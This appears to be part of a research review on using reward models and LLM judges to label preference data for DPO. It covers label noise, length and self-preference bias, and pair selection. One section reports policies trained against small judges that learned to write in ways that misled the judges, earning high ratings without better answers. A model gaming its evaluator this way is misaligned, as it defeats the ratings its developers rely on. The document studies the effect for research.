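Tests that replace a judge with a reward model have produced the clearest conflicts between benchmark scores and training results. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had two annotators score four responses to each prompt, then trained Tülu 3 8B SFT with DPO on each annotator's preference pairs. One annotator was a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that scored 94.3 on the original RewardBench, the highest at the time. The other was Llama 3.1 70B, a prompted judge that scored 84.0.

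Training on the judge's labels produced the better policy on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average. A 10-point lead on RewardBench therefore did not help in choosing between the two annotators. This fits Frick and colleagues' finding that scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the scores of the trained policies.

Melikidze and colleagues also report training results that conflict with RewardBench 2 scores. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores about 0.84 on the benchmark, while their chosen judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scores 0.744. In early experiments, using the reward model's scores as labels made the fine-tuned models significantly worse, so they kept the judge.

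The paper reports this failure in one sentence, without training scores, the number of runs or a description of the setup. The failure is evidence that a high score on RewardBench 2 doesn't guarantee useful labels, but the report doesn't show how large the damage was, how often it would recur, or whether other reward models would cause it. The *AIR* result makes a one-off mistake less likely, because it supports the same conclusion with a different Skywork model and the same 8-billion-parameter starting policy.

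Several explanations remain untested:

- **Extreme scores.** Choosing the best of 30 responses also selects for the reward model's errors, because the top response may be one that it badly overrates. The more responses there are to choose from, the more this matters.
- **Unfamiliar responses.** The 30 response models were very varied, and the reward model may be less reliable on text unlike its training data.
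- **A consistent preference.** A reward model that favours one style or one group of response models would make the same kind of error across the dataset.
- **The setup.** An early experiment may have used unsuitable training settings or passed text to the reward model in the wrong format.

One experiment could separate the first explanation from the others. The developer would select the two responses in each pair in advance, so that the annotators decide only which one to mark as chosen. If the reward model's labels then worked as well as the judge's, the problem would be how the reward model had picked responses from the pool.

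The reward model's internal features must be of some use for the task. Melikidze and colleagues trained small networks to predict which pairs were worth labelling, using the output of another model from the same Skywork series. Two of the selection rules that used these networks were among the best in the study. Selecting pairs is a different job from labelling them, however, and the judge still decided which response in each selected pair was better.

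A third result agrees with the benchmark order. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B as a judge called RISE. It scored 92.7 on RewardBench, and GPT-4o scored 86.7. They then sampled 16 responses to each prompt from an internal model at China Telecom. Each judge compared the responses in a knockout tournament, and the two best and two worst formed the pairs for DPO.

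| Labels | Overall | Language | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.20 | 7.61 | 7.41 |
| GPT-4o | 7.40 | 7.95 | 7.68 |
| RISE, 32B | 7.60 | 7.97 | 7.79 |

The scores are from AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark on which GPT-4o rates the answers from 1 to 10. Training on RISE's labels raised the overall score twice as much as training on GPT-4o's. The overall scores are puzzling, though, because each is lower than both the language score and the reasoning score it combines. If the overall score were the plain average of the two, RISE's lead would be about 0.07 instead of 0.20. Because the runs were not repeated and the starting model is private, the results are fair evidence that the smaller, trained judge's labels were about as useful as GPT-4o's, but only weak evidence that they were better.

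### The same judge with different prompts

He and colleagues also kept the annotator fixed and changed its instructions. Llama 3.1 70B labelled the same responses with six prompts, and each set of labels supplied the same number of DPO pairs. The simplest prompt gave the judge one response to rate from 0 to 9. The others gave it two responses to rate, and the team averaged the ratings over both orders of the responses.

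| Prompt | Average | Arena-Hard | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 | 13.8 | 24.3 |
| One response | 43.45 | 33.8 | 26.4 |
| Two responses | 41.47 | 31.9 | 24.8 |
| Two, with guidelines | 41.30 | 31.8 | 23.5 |
| Two, with an explanation | 41.75 | 32.7 | 23.8 |
| Two, with guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 | 31.9 | 22.9 |
| Two, with detailed guidelines and an explanation | 40.33 | 29.6 | 23.8 |

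Averaged over five benchmarks, rating one response at a time beat rating two together by 2.0 points and the most elaborate prompt by 3.1 points. Asking for an explanation made almost no difference. The first two gaps are larger than the 0.7 points between the best and worst of the five Tülu 3 judges, although the two studies used different benchmarks.

Nearly half of the 2-point advantage comes from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. The advantage also appears on LiveBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. On that benchmark, four of the five prompts with two responses left the policy slightly worse than before preference training.

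Tests against fixed labels would suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o's most probable ratings without reasoning and found that it was more accurate on RewardBench when it saw both responses in one prompt. The judges and tasks differ, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. He and colleagues suggest that two long responses overload the judge's context. Another possibility is that separate ratings are on a more consistent scale across all the responses to a prompt, which helps when a developer uses them to choose pairs.

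#### Written ratings against expected scores

*AIR* compared three ways to get a score from the same judge with the single-response prompt: the integer it writes at temperature 0, the expected score over the tokens "0" to "9", and the average of five ratings sampled at temperature 1. Surprisingly, the written integer produced the best policy, beating the expected score by 1.4 points and the five-sample average by 1.9.

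In tests against fixed labels, the expected score usually beats the written integer because it can order responses that the integer leaves tied. In training, that advantage may disappear or reverse. Two responses with the same integer rating can't form a preference pair, so the written rating automatically discards close pairs. The expected score can separate responses rated 7.02 and 6.98, but a label based on such a small difference is much less reliable, and DPO treats it like any other.

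Another experiment by He and colleagues supports this explanation. Policies trained on pairs rated 2 or 3 points apart scored 1.3 points higher on average than policies trained on pairs rated 1 point apart. If pairs less than 1 point apart are even less useful, including them could account for much of the expected score's deficit. The five-sample average also allows gaps smaller than 1 point, and it did worse too.

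He and colleagues instead blame random sampling for the weakness of the average and quirks of tokenization for the weakness of the expected score. Splitting "10" into two tokens can't be the problem, because the scale stops at 9. A better test would train on the same pairs with both kinds of label, or require a minimum gap of 1 point in expected score. Until someone runs one, a developer who uses expected scores can reduce the risk by discarding pairs with small gaps.

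#### How much the annotator matters

Other choices in the same pipeline had larger effects than the choice of annotator. Controlling for the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, policies trained on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 did 9.4 points better than those trained on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. Policies trained on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 did 5.4 points better than those trained on pairs with a gap of 4 or more.

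The source of the responses mattered even more. The next table covers three benchmarks. In all three training sets, half the responses came from the policy's own SFT model and half from other models.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average |
|---|---|---|
| From either source | From either source | 29.4 |
| Always the policy's own | Always another model's | 23.4 |
| Always another model's | Always the policy's own | 15.9 |

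The starting model averaged 16.9 on these benchmarks, so training on the last set made it slightly worse. With labels like these, DPO can reduce its loss just by making text like the policy's own less likely. A judge that strongly favoured other models' writing would make a dataset more like this one, even if most of its labels were correct.

The team repeated its main experiments with UltraFeedback prompts and Qwen2.5-72B as the annotator and reached the same conclusions. That makes the findings about prompts and pairs more general. But both annotators have more than 70 billion parameters, and a small judge might benefit more from guidelines or an explanation.

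### Weighting labels by confidence

A developer can also keep a weak annotator and rely less on its doubtful labels. Afzali and colleagues trained small annotators that gained little accuracy from size. They found that training a policy on only the pairs a weak annotator was most confident about gave substantially better results than training on the full set of human labels.

Their method, confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO), keeps all the pairs but gives confident labels more influence. It can be combined with DPO or related training objectives. In its general form, the loss for a pair is:

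weighted loss = w · (ordinary loss)

The weight w rises with the annotator's confidence. A simple choice would be w = 2q − 1, where q is the probability the annotator assigns to the response it prefers.

The geometric method for soft labels applies the same factor inside the loss rather than to the whole loss. The two methods give equal gradients at the start of training, but once the policy ranks a pair correctly, the gradient shrinks sooner when the whole loss is weighted. For a pair with w = 0.2 and a gap of 3, weighting the whole loss gives a gradient less than a seventh as large as the geometric method does.

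A policy trained with CW-PO and only 20% of the human annotations outperformed one trained with standard DPO on all of them. The result is promising for developers who can't afford a large judge or many human labels, but it doesn't show that weak models label better than people, because the comparison changes both the source of the labels and the weight of each pair. Human labels on close pairs are noisy too, so weighting human-labeled pairs in the same way might improve training by as much.

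The method also depends on confident labels being correct more often than less confident ones, although the probabilities themselves can be too high or too low. It fails if the annotator is confidently wrong about one kind of response, because those errors then get the most weight.

### Judges that supply rewards during training

The experiment that varies judge size most systematically, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, uses judges to provide rewards instead of labels. It trains smaller Qwen3 judges on ratings from 0 to 9 given by a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, which also rates the final policies.

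Judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to give a rating directly. Others with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to reason before rating, first by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded matching its ratings. Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained for up to 1,200 steps, with the judge's expected score as the reward.

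When a policy was trained with a judge that didn't reason, its reward kept rising, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while its rating from gpt-oss-120b always rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges generally allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

The ratings gpt-oss-120b gave to policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept rising. But policies trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge got worse later in training, though less severely than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart.

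| Judge that supplied rewards | Reasoning | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policy's rating from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | No | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-14B with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | No | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B, not trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | Yes | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 89.3 | Kept rising |

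Agreement with the reference judge was a poor predictor of whether policies improved in training. It is measured here by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 100 when agreement is perfect. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained with it still deteriorated. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had the lowest agreement, yet the policies trained with it kept improving, according to the reference judge.

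The length of the judge's reasoning also affected both its agreement score and the policies trained with it. Versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43, 200 and 980 tokens before each rating had agreement scores of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. Policies trained with the 43-token version deteriorated most, and policies trained with either shorter version did worse on average than those trained with the 980-token version.

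#### High ratings without better answers

The rising ratings don't mean that the policies became more useful. The team read 100 responses from a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the policy consistently wrote in a way that misled judges instead of answering well. Ratings climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and much faster afterwards, which suggests that the policy learned this strategy late in training.

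The strategy also worked on other judges. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 compares responses with a baseline, the same policy won 89.6% of the time, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Adding rules to the reference judge's prompt to block the strategy didn't solve the problem.

The table therefore doesn't establish that reasoning judges produce better policies. The judges whose policies got the highest ratings had been trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so they may share its weaknesses as well as its standards. If so, the reference judge would also overrate outputs that the smaller judge overrates. Policies trained with a reasoning judge that lacked this training got high ratings only from that judge.

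The finding about size is more useful for preference labelling. Policies trained against larger non-reasoning judges improved for longer before they began to exploit the judge. Labelling a dataset once before training avoids that risk, but regularly sampling from the latest policy and labelling the new responses reintroduces some of it.

### Who grades the trained policies

In many of these experiments, another language model judges the final policies, and it is sometimes related to the annotator.

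| Annotators compared | Evaluator of the policies | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Five judges for Tülu 3 | Mostly benchmarks with checkable answers; GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 | Another release of GPT-4 Turbo was an annotator |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and people | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Different developer from both AI annotators |
| GPT-4o and RISE | GPT-4o | Also an annotator, and its judgments helped train RISE |
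| Fine-tuned Qwen3 judges | gpt-oss-120b, then GPT-4.1 | gpt-oss-120b's ratings trained the judges |

An evaluator doesn't always favour the policy trained on labels from a related annotator. In the Tülu 3 comparison, the policy trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels scored 20.6 on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge. Two of the other four policies scored higher. GPT-4o also scored the policy trained on RISE's labels above the one trained on GPT-4o's own labels. But RISE had learned from GPT-4o's judgments, so that test can't show whether an unrelated evaluator would also prefer the RISE policy.

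Xu and colleagues used an evaluator from another developer, which removes the most obvious connection but not the biases that many language models share, such as favoring long or confident answers. These shared biases would make AI labels look better relative to human labels. Human labels still won on dialogue, so their true advantage there may be larger than 6.5 points.

In *AIR*, rating one response at a time beat rating two together by 2.6 points on the three benchmarks that use a language-model judge, and by 1.0 point on the two that have checkable answers instead. The gain on the benchmarks without a judge makes the finding more credible, though it is smaller. The gap was much wider for preference training as a whole, which added 14.2 points on the judged benchmarks and 2.3 on the others.

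That difference isn't necessarily bias. Preference training mainly changes how a model writes and what it includes, and benchmarks with checkable answers measure little of this. Only people can settle how much of the larger gain is real, and blind votes like those that Frick and colleagues collected are expensive. Having people compare a few hundred responses from the two leading policies would cost less. With 400 votes, they could distinguish a true preference of 57% to 43% from an even split about 80% of the time, but usually not one of 52% to 48%.

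## Why the same error rate can do different damage

Two judges with the same error rate can produce datasets of very different value. Random errors mostly weaken what a model learns, while errors that correlate with a feature such as length teach it a false preference. The quality gap between the two responses in a pair also matters, because it affects how hard the pair is to label and how much the model can learn from a correct label.

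### Random flips

Suppose an annotator reverses each label with probability e, whatever the pair contains. At the start of training, a correct label and a flipped one push a reward model or DPO policy equally hard in opposite directions. Compared with error-free labels, the average push is:

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

With 1,000 pairs and a flip rate of 10%, 900 labels push training in the right direction and 100 push it in the wrong direction. The 100 wrong labels cancel 100 of the right ones, which leaves the equivalent of 800 correct labels.

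| Flip rate | Signal left | Pairs needed to match 1,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | about 1,600 |
| 25% | 50% | 4,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 25,000 |
| 45% | 10% | 100,000 |

The last column is 1,000/(1 − 2e)², because detecting a signal half as strong against the same noise takes about four times as much data.

Random flips also limit how far apart the scores move, because a 10% flip rate acts on average like a soft label of 0.9. The order of the responses stays correct as long as the flip rate is below 50%. Above that, the model learns the opposite preference. This happened to the worst of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on flipped labels.

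In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a careless human annotator as someone who tosses a coin on some pairs and judges the others properly. Half the coin tosses give the right label, so tossing a coin on 20% of pairs has the same effect as flipping 10% of the labels. They cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets.

### Errors that follow a feature

Two hypothetical judges are both right on 90% of pairs. The better response is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half.

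| | Random errors | Errors that favour length |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the better response is longer | 90% | 98% |
| Accuracy when the better response is shorter | 90% | 82% |
| Pairs in which the judge chooses the longer response | 50% | 58% |
| Weight a reward model learns for quality | 2.20 | 2.70 |
| Weight it learns for length | 0 | 1.19 |

The weights come from a simple Bradley–Terry model. Its score gap is the quality weight plus the length weight when the better response is longer, and the quality weight minus the length weight when it is shorter. For the second judge, the chance of choosing the better response is 98% when it is longer (2.70 + 1.19) and 82% when it is shorter (2.70 − 1.19). When two responses are equally good, the second judge's reward model gives the longer one a 77% chance of winning, compared with 50% for the reward model trained on random errors.

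More data averages out only the random errors. The first judge's 50% varies by chance by about 1 percentage point with 1,000 pairs and about 0.1 with 100,000. The second judge's figure settles at 58%, so a model trained on more pairs learns the preference for length more reliably.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, give a general form of this result. When a model trains only on N pairs with AI labels, the mean squared error of its gradient is:

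B² + σ²/N

Here B is the size of the difference between the average gradient from AI labels and the average gradient from human labels, and σ² measures how much the gradient varies between pairs. Using ten times as many pairs reduces the second term to a tenth but leaves B² unchanged. Random flips also contribute to B, since they shrink the average gradient, but they don't add a preference for length.

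DPO can also amplify a consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses far beyond anything in the data. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) tested this with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After training on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81.1. Reversing the labels reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it almost unchanged at 6.1. This is an extreme case because every pair with a difference in headings differed in the same direction.

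### Measured effects of label noise

An early study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), varied the noise rate on two tasks. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points reduced performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could reduce it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise, but fewer than half when the labels were completely random.

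The accelerating loss fits the formula, in which raising the flip rate from 0% to 5% removes a tenth of the signal, while raising it from 40% to 45% removes half of what is left. The study also found that three types of noise did similar harm at the same rate, and concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. The two judges with 90% accuracy illustrate why that conclusion can't hold for every kind of error.

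Frankel and colleagues tested both kinds of error. For random errors, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on UltraFeedback pairs. When they used only 5% of the pairs, all correctly labeled, the policy ranked 64% of held-out pairs correctly. Adding the other 95%, with a tenth of their labels flipped, raised this to 67%.

For systematic errors, they used small reward models as annotators, which disagreed with people mainly over verbosity and formatting. They pooled the models' labels with human labels for 5% of the pairs and trained a larger reward model on the combined set. Human labels alone gave an accuracy of 66%.

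| Annotator | Agreement with human labels | Accuracy after training on pooled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 64% |
| Untrained model | 50% | 55% |

Adding GPT-2 Large's labels made the reward model slightly worse, although about two thirds of them were correct. The formula implies that, with random errors, the pooled dataset would have been equivalent to about 2.5 times as many human labels as the 5% alone. The drop in performance therefore suggests that the errors were systematic.

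The evidence is not strong, however, because other results in the same experiment are hard to explain. The paper's correction method reached 78% with the Qwen annotator but only 76% with the more accurate Llama annotator. It also reached 71% with the untrained annotator, whose labels should carry no information. Differences of a few points may therefore come from chance or training details.

### How the quality gap changes the judge's task

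A judge needs little skill to tell a good answer from a bad one, but much more to choose between two good answers. Suppose a judge scores each response on a five-point scale with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5, and a better judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.25. The table shows the resulting label errors for three gaps in quality between the two responses.

| Quality gap | Label errors, ordinary judge | Signal left | Label errors, better judge | Signal left |
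|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 35% | 30% | 22% | 56% |
| 0.96 | 9% | 82% | 0.3% | 99% |
| 2.78 | below 0.1% | 100% | below 0.1% | 100% |

The better judge nearly doubles the signal from the pairs with the smallest gap but adds none to those with the widest. The error sizes are invented, but the gaps are averages from datasets that Melikidze and colleagues built with different selection rules. Real datasets contain a range of gaps, so even one with a wide average will include some hard pairs.

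### Labels from model size alone

Geng and colleagues tested whether delta learning, which always labels the larger model's response as better, can replace a judge. For the Tülu 3 prompts, they generated every chosen response with Qwen2.5 3B and every rejected response with Qwen2.5 1.5B. For comparison, they had GPT-4o relabel the same pairs, and they trained Tülu 3 8B SFT with DPO on each version.

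| Labels | Average of 11 benchmarks | MATH | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 31.2 | 71.3 | 46.8 |
| Larger model wins | 63.4 | 42.6 | 78.6 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 40.6 | 79.5 | 62.4 |

The original Tülu 3 preference data, with responses from much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels, produced an average of 63.0.

The size rule and GPT-4o agreed on 80.5% of pairs. If GPT-4o had been right every time, the size rule would have had an error rate of 19.5% and kept only 61% of the signal. Yet it produced an equally good policy. Either GPT-4o also made many mistakes, or a weaker signal was enough for the policy to learn from these pairs, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

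#### The AlpacaEval 2 difference

The clearest disadvantage of GPT-4o's labels was on AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues attribute this to length bias. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote responses about 200 characters longer there, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects its win rates for length. This explanation is plausible but untested, and relabelling pairs of similar length would show whether the deficit disappears.

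#### How large a gap is enough

The team also built 21 datasets, one for every pair of sizes in the Qwen2.5 family from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. Policy performance rose with the average rating gap between the two models until the gap reached about 0.55, and then levelled off.

Training on two of the datasets made the policy worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72B model and the rejected responses from the 32B or 14B model. During training, the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses both fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the policy's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. Such pairs can do harm even when every label is correct, so a better judge would not prevent this harm.

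### Nine selection rules under one judge

Melikidze and colleagues used the same judge throughout and varied which two of 30 responses formed each pair. The table gives the judge's average scores and the gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Selection rule | Chosen score | Rejected score | Mean DPO gain | Reward model gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
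| Two strong candidates (MaxMinLCB) | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Two strong candidates (double Thompson sampling) | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Best of four and a random other (UltraFeedback) | 4.75 | 3.81 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best and worst of 30 (MaxMin) | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
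| Probable best and probable worst (DRTS) | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B (DeltaQwen) | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Across the nine rules, the DPO gain correlates with the score gap at 0.87, but with the chosen score at only 0.28. The two rules designed to select strong candidates did so, but produced some of the least useful pairs. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained a better policy than 60,000 random pairs. Because small networks select the pairs, the judge has to rate only two responses per prompt instead of all 30.

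The gains kept growing well beyond a gap of 0.55, where Geng and colleagues saw a plateau. Random pairs have an average gap of 0.96, yet DRTS raised the policy's average by almost three times as much as they did. The two studies used different judges, response pools and benchmarks, so a developer shouldn't treat 0.55 as a general threshold.

The DeltaQwen pairs were best for DPO and worst for reward models. The size of their gap can't explain this, since it is in the middle of the range. Melikidze and colleagues blame a lack of diversity. A reward model can fit all of these labels by learning to tell Qwen3 32B's writing from Qwen3 0.6B's. This helps little on RewardBench 2, where, for example, all four responses to a Precise IF question come from the same model.

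DeltaQwen's lead in DPO also depends on AlpacaEval 2. Without that benchmark, its mean gain is 0.077 and that of DRTS is 0.083. The order of the top rules is also uncertain because the gains were lower than in the table when the team repeated two of them with five seeds, averaging 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB. Both are still more than twice the gain from random pairs.

#### Comparison with the choice of judge

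On a 100-point scale, the best and worst selection rules are 12.1 points apart, while the best and worst of the five judges in the Tülu 3 comparison were 0.7 points apart. Without AlpacaEval 2, the ranges are 7.0 and 0.5 points. These figures suggest that a developer who already has a strong judge will gain more from choosing better pairs than from replacing the judge. They don't show that a weak judge would do equally well, because all five Tülu 3 judges were strong and the remaining benchmarks differ between the two comparisons.

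The pool of responses matters for the same reason. When Melikidze and colleagues kept only responses from the 15 largest models, the DPO policy became much worse. Using only the 15 smallest worked reasonably well, and a pool of the five largest and five smallest was competitive with all 30.

The advantage of wide gaps may be smaller with algorithms other than DPO. Random pairs, UltraFeedback pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO, but only on large datasets.

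### Sources of systematic error

#### Length

A judge's preference for length changes a label only if it outweighs the difference in quality. If a judge adds 0.3 points to the longer response, it mislabels pairs in which the shorter response is better by less than 0.3. That could affect many pairs of strong candidates but hardly any pairs with a quality gap above 2 points.

A wide quality gap between two responses makes the judge less likely to mislabel them, but the dataset can still be biased toward length. When the judge also picks the best and worst of 30 responses, its preference for longer responses affects which ones enter the pair. The chosen responses can then be longer on average even if every one is better than its rejected partner. Counting label errors would not reveal this bias, but a developer can check for it by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, as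 projects that limit the difference do.

#### A model's own outputs and those of its relatives

Researchers had already found that prompted judges favour their own text, and Malik and colleagues looked for the same bias in reward models. They collected responses from eight models to 977 prompts and scored them with reward models built on different base models. Because reward models use different scales, the team converted each prompt's scores into ranks.

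The reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or from its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. Every reward model ranked the same responses, so differences in quality between the eight models can't explain the result. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the team separated reward models by training data. Reward models trained on the Tülu 3 preference data also ranked Tülu responses higher than reward models trained on Skywork data did.

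A judge's slight preference for its own model family's style, like a small bonus for length, mostly affects close pairs. It could matter in the setup of Melikidze and colleagues, where a Qwen3 judge rates a pool that includes several Qwen models. The errors would consistently favour Qwen's style, so a larger dataset would not remove them.

#### Labels based on model size

Labeling the larger model's response as the better one also produces systematic errors. Qwen2.5 3B is easier to trick into answering harmful requests than Qwen2.5 1.5B, so on prompts that try to do this, the rule tends to label the less safe response as the better one. After training on pairs labeled this way, the policy's average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7.

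Geng and colleagues think the reversed difference in safety explains why this dataset did the most damage. That reversal can't explain the whole drop, because the score also fell to 79.1 with the original Tülu 3 data and to 82.0 with pairs from Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, where the larger model is safer. They suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets share, also contributed to the drop.

#### Saturated scores

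Score saturation is worst among strong responses. With MaxMinLCB, the chosen and rejected responses averaged 4.86 and 4.68 out of 5, which leaves little room to rank them. Melikidze and colleagues also used saturation to explain why InfoMax, which selects uncertain comparisons, mostly picked smaller, older and more erratic models. Recent large models got nearly perfect scores too consistently to be picked often.

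If a program breaks ties between whole-number ratings at random, the tied pairs add noise but no signal. Using the expected score instead recovers part of the signal. In Wang and colleagues' test, the expected score ordered 72% of GPT-4o's tied pairs correctly. If the errors are random, that would leave 44% of the signal on those pairs (72% correct minus 28% wrong).

### Where a larger judge or finer scores should matter most

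None of these experiments varied both the judge and the gap within pairs, so the following is inference from separate results.

A larger judge should help most when a developer can't avoid close pairs. Such pairs are likely when all the responses come from one capable policy, as in the pipelines that sample four answers from their own SFT model. A larger judge should also help when the better response is the correct one and the judge has to work out the answer, since larger judges kept an advantage on such questions even over smaller judges trained for the task.

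Finer scores should help most when choosing among many strong responses, because whole-number ratings leave several candidates tied at the top. If a pair combines a strong model's answer with a much weaker one's, a small judge with whole-number ratings would already get most labels right, so a larger judge and finer scores should help least there.

A better judge may not be worth the cost for close pairs, however. The pairs of two strong candidates improved the DPO policy by only about 0.02, even with a 235-billion-parameter judge and expected scores. A more accurate judge could correct some of the labels, but it can't widen the quality gap that DPO learns from. If the developer can add weaker responses to the pool, that is probably a cheaper way to improve the policy.

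Using a larger judge may do little to reduce systematic errors, such as preferring a response because it is longer or comes from a related model. A larger judge makes fewer of these errors only if it is less biased or better at distinguishing the quality of responses, and developers can't infer either from its size.

A direct test would have a small and a large judge each label one set of close pairs and one set of wide pairs, giving four datasets from the same prompts. If the inference is right, the choice of judge would change the policy more when it is trained on the close pairs.
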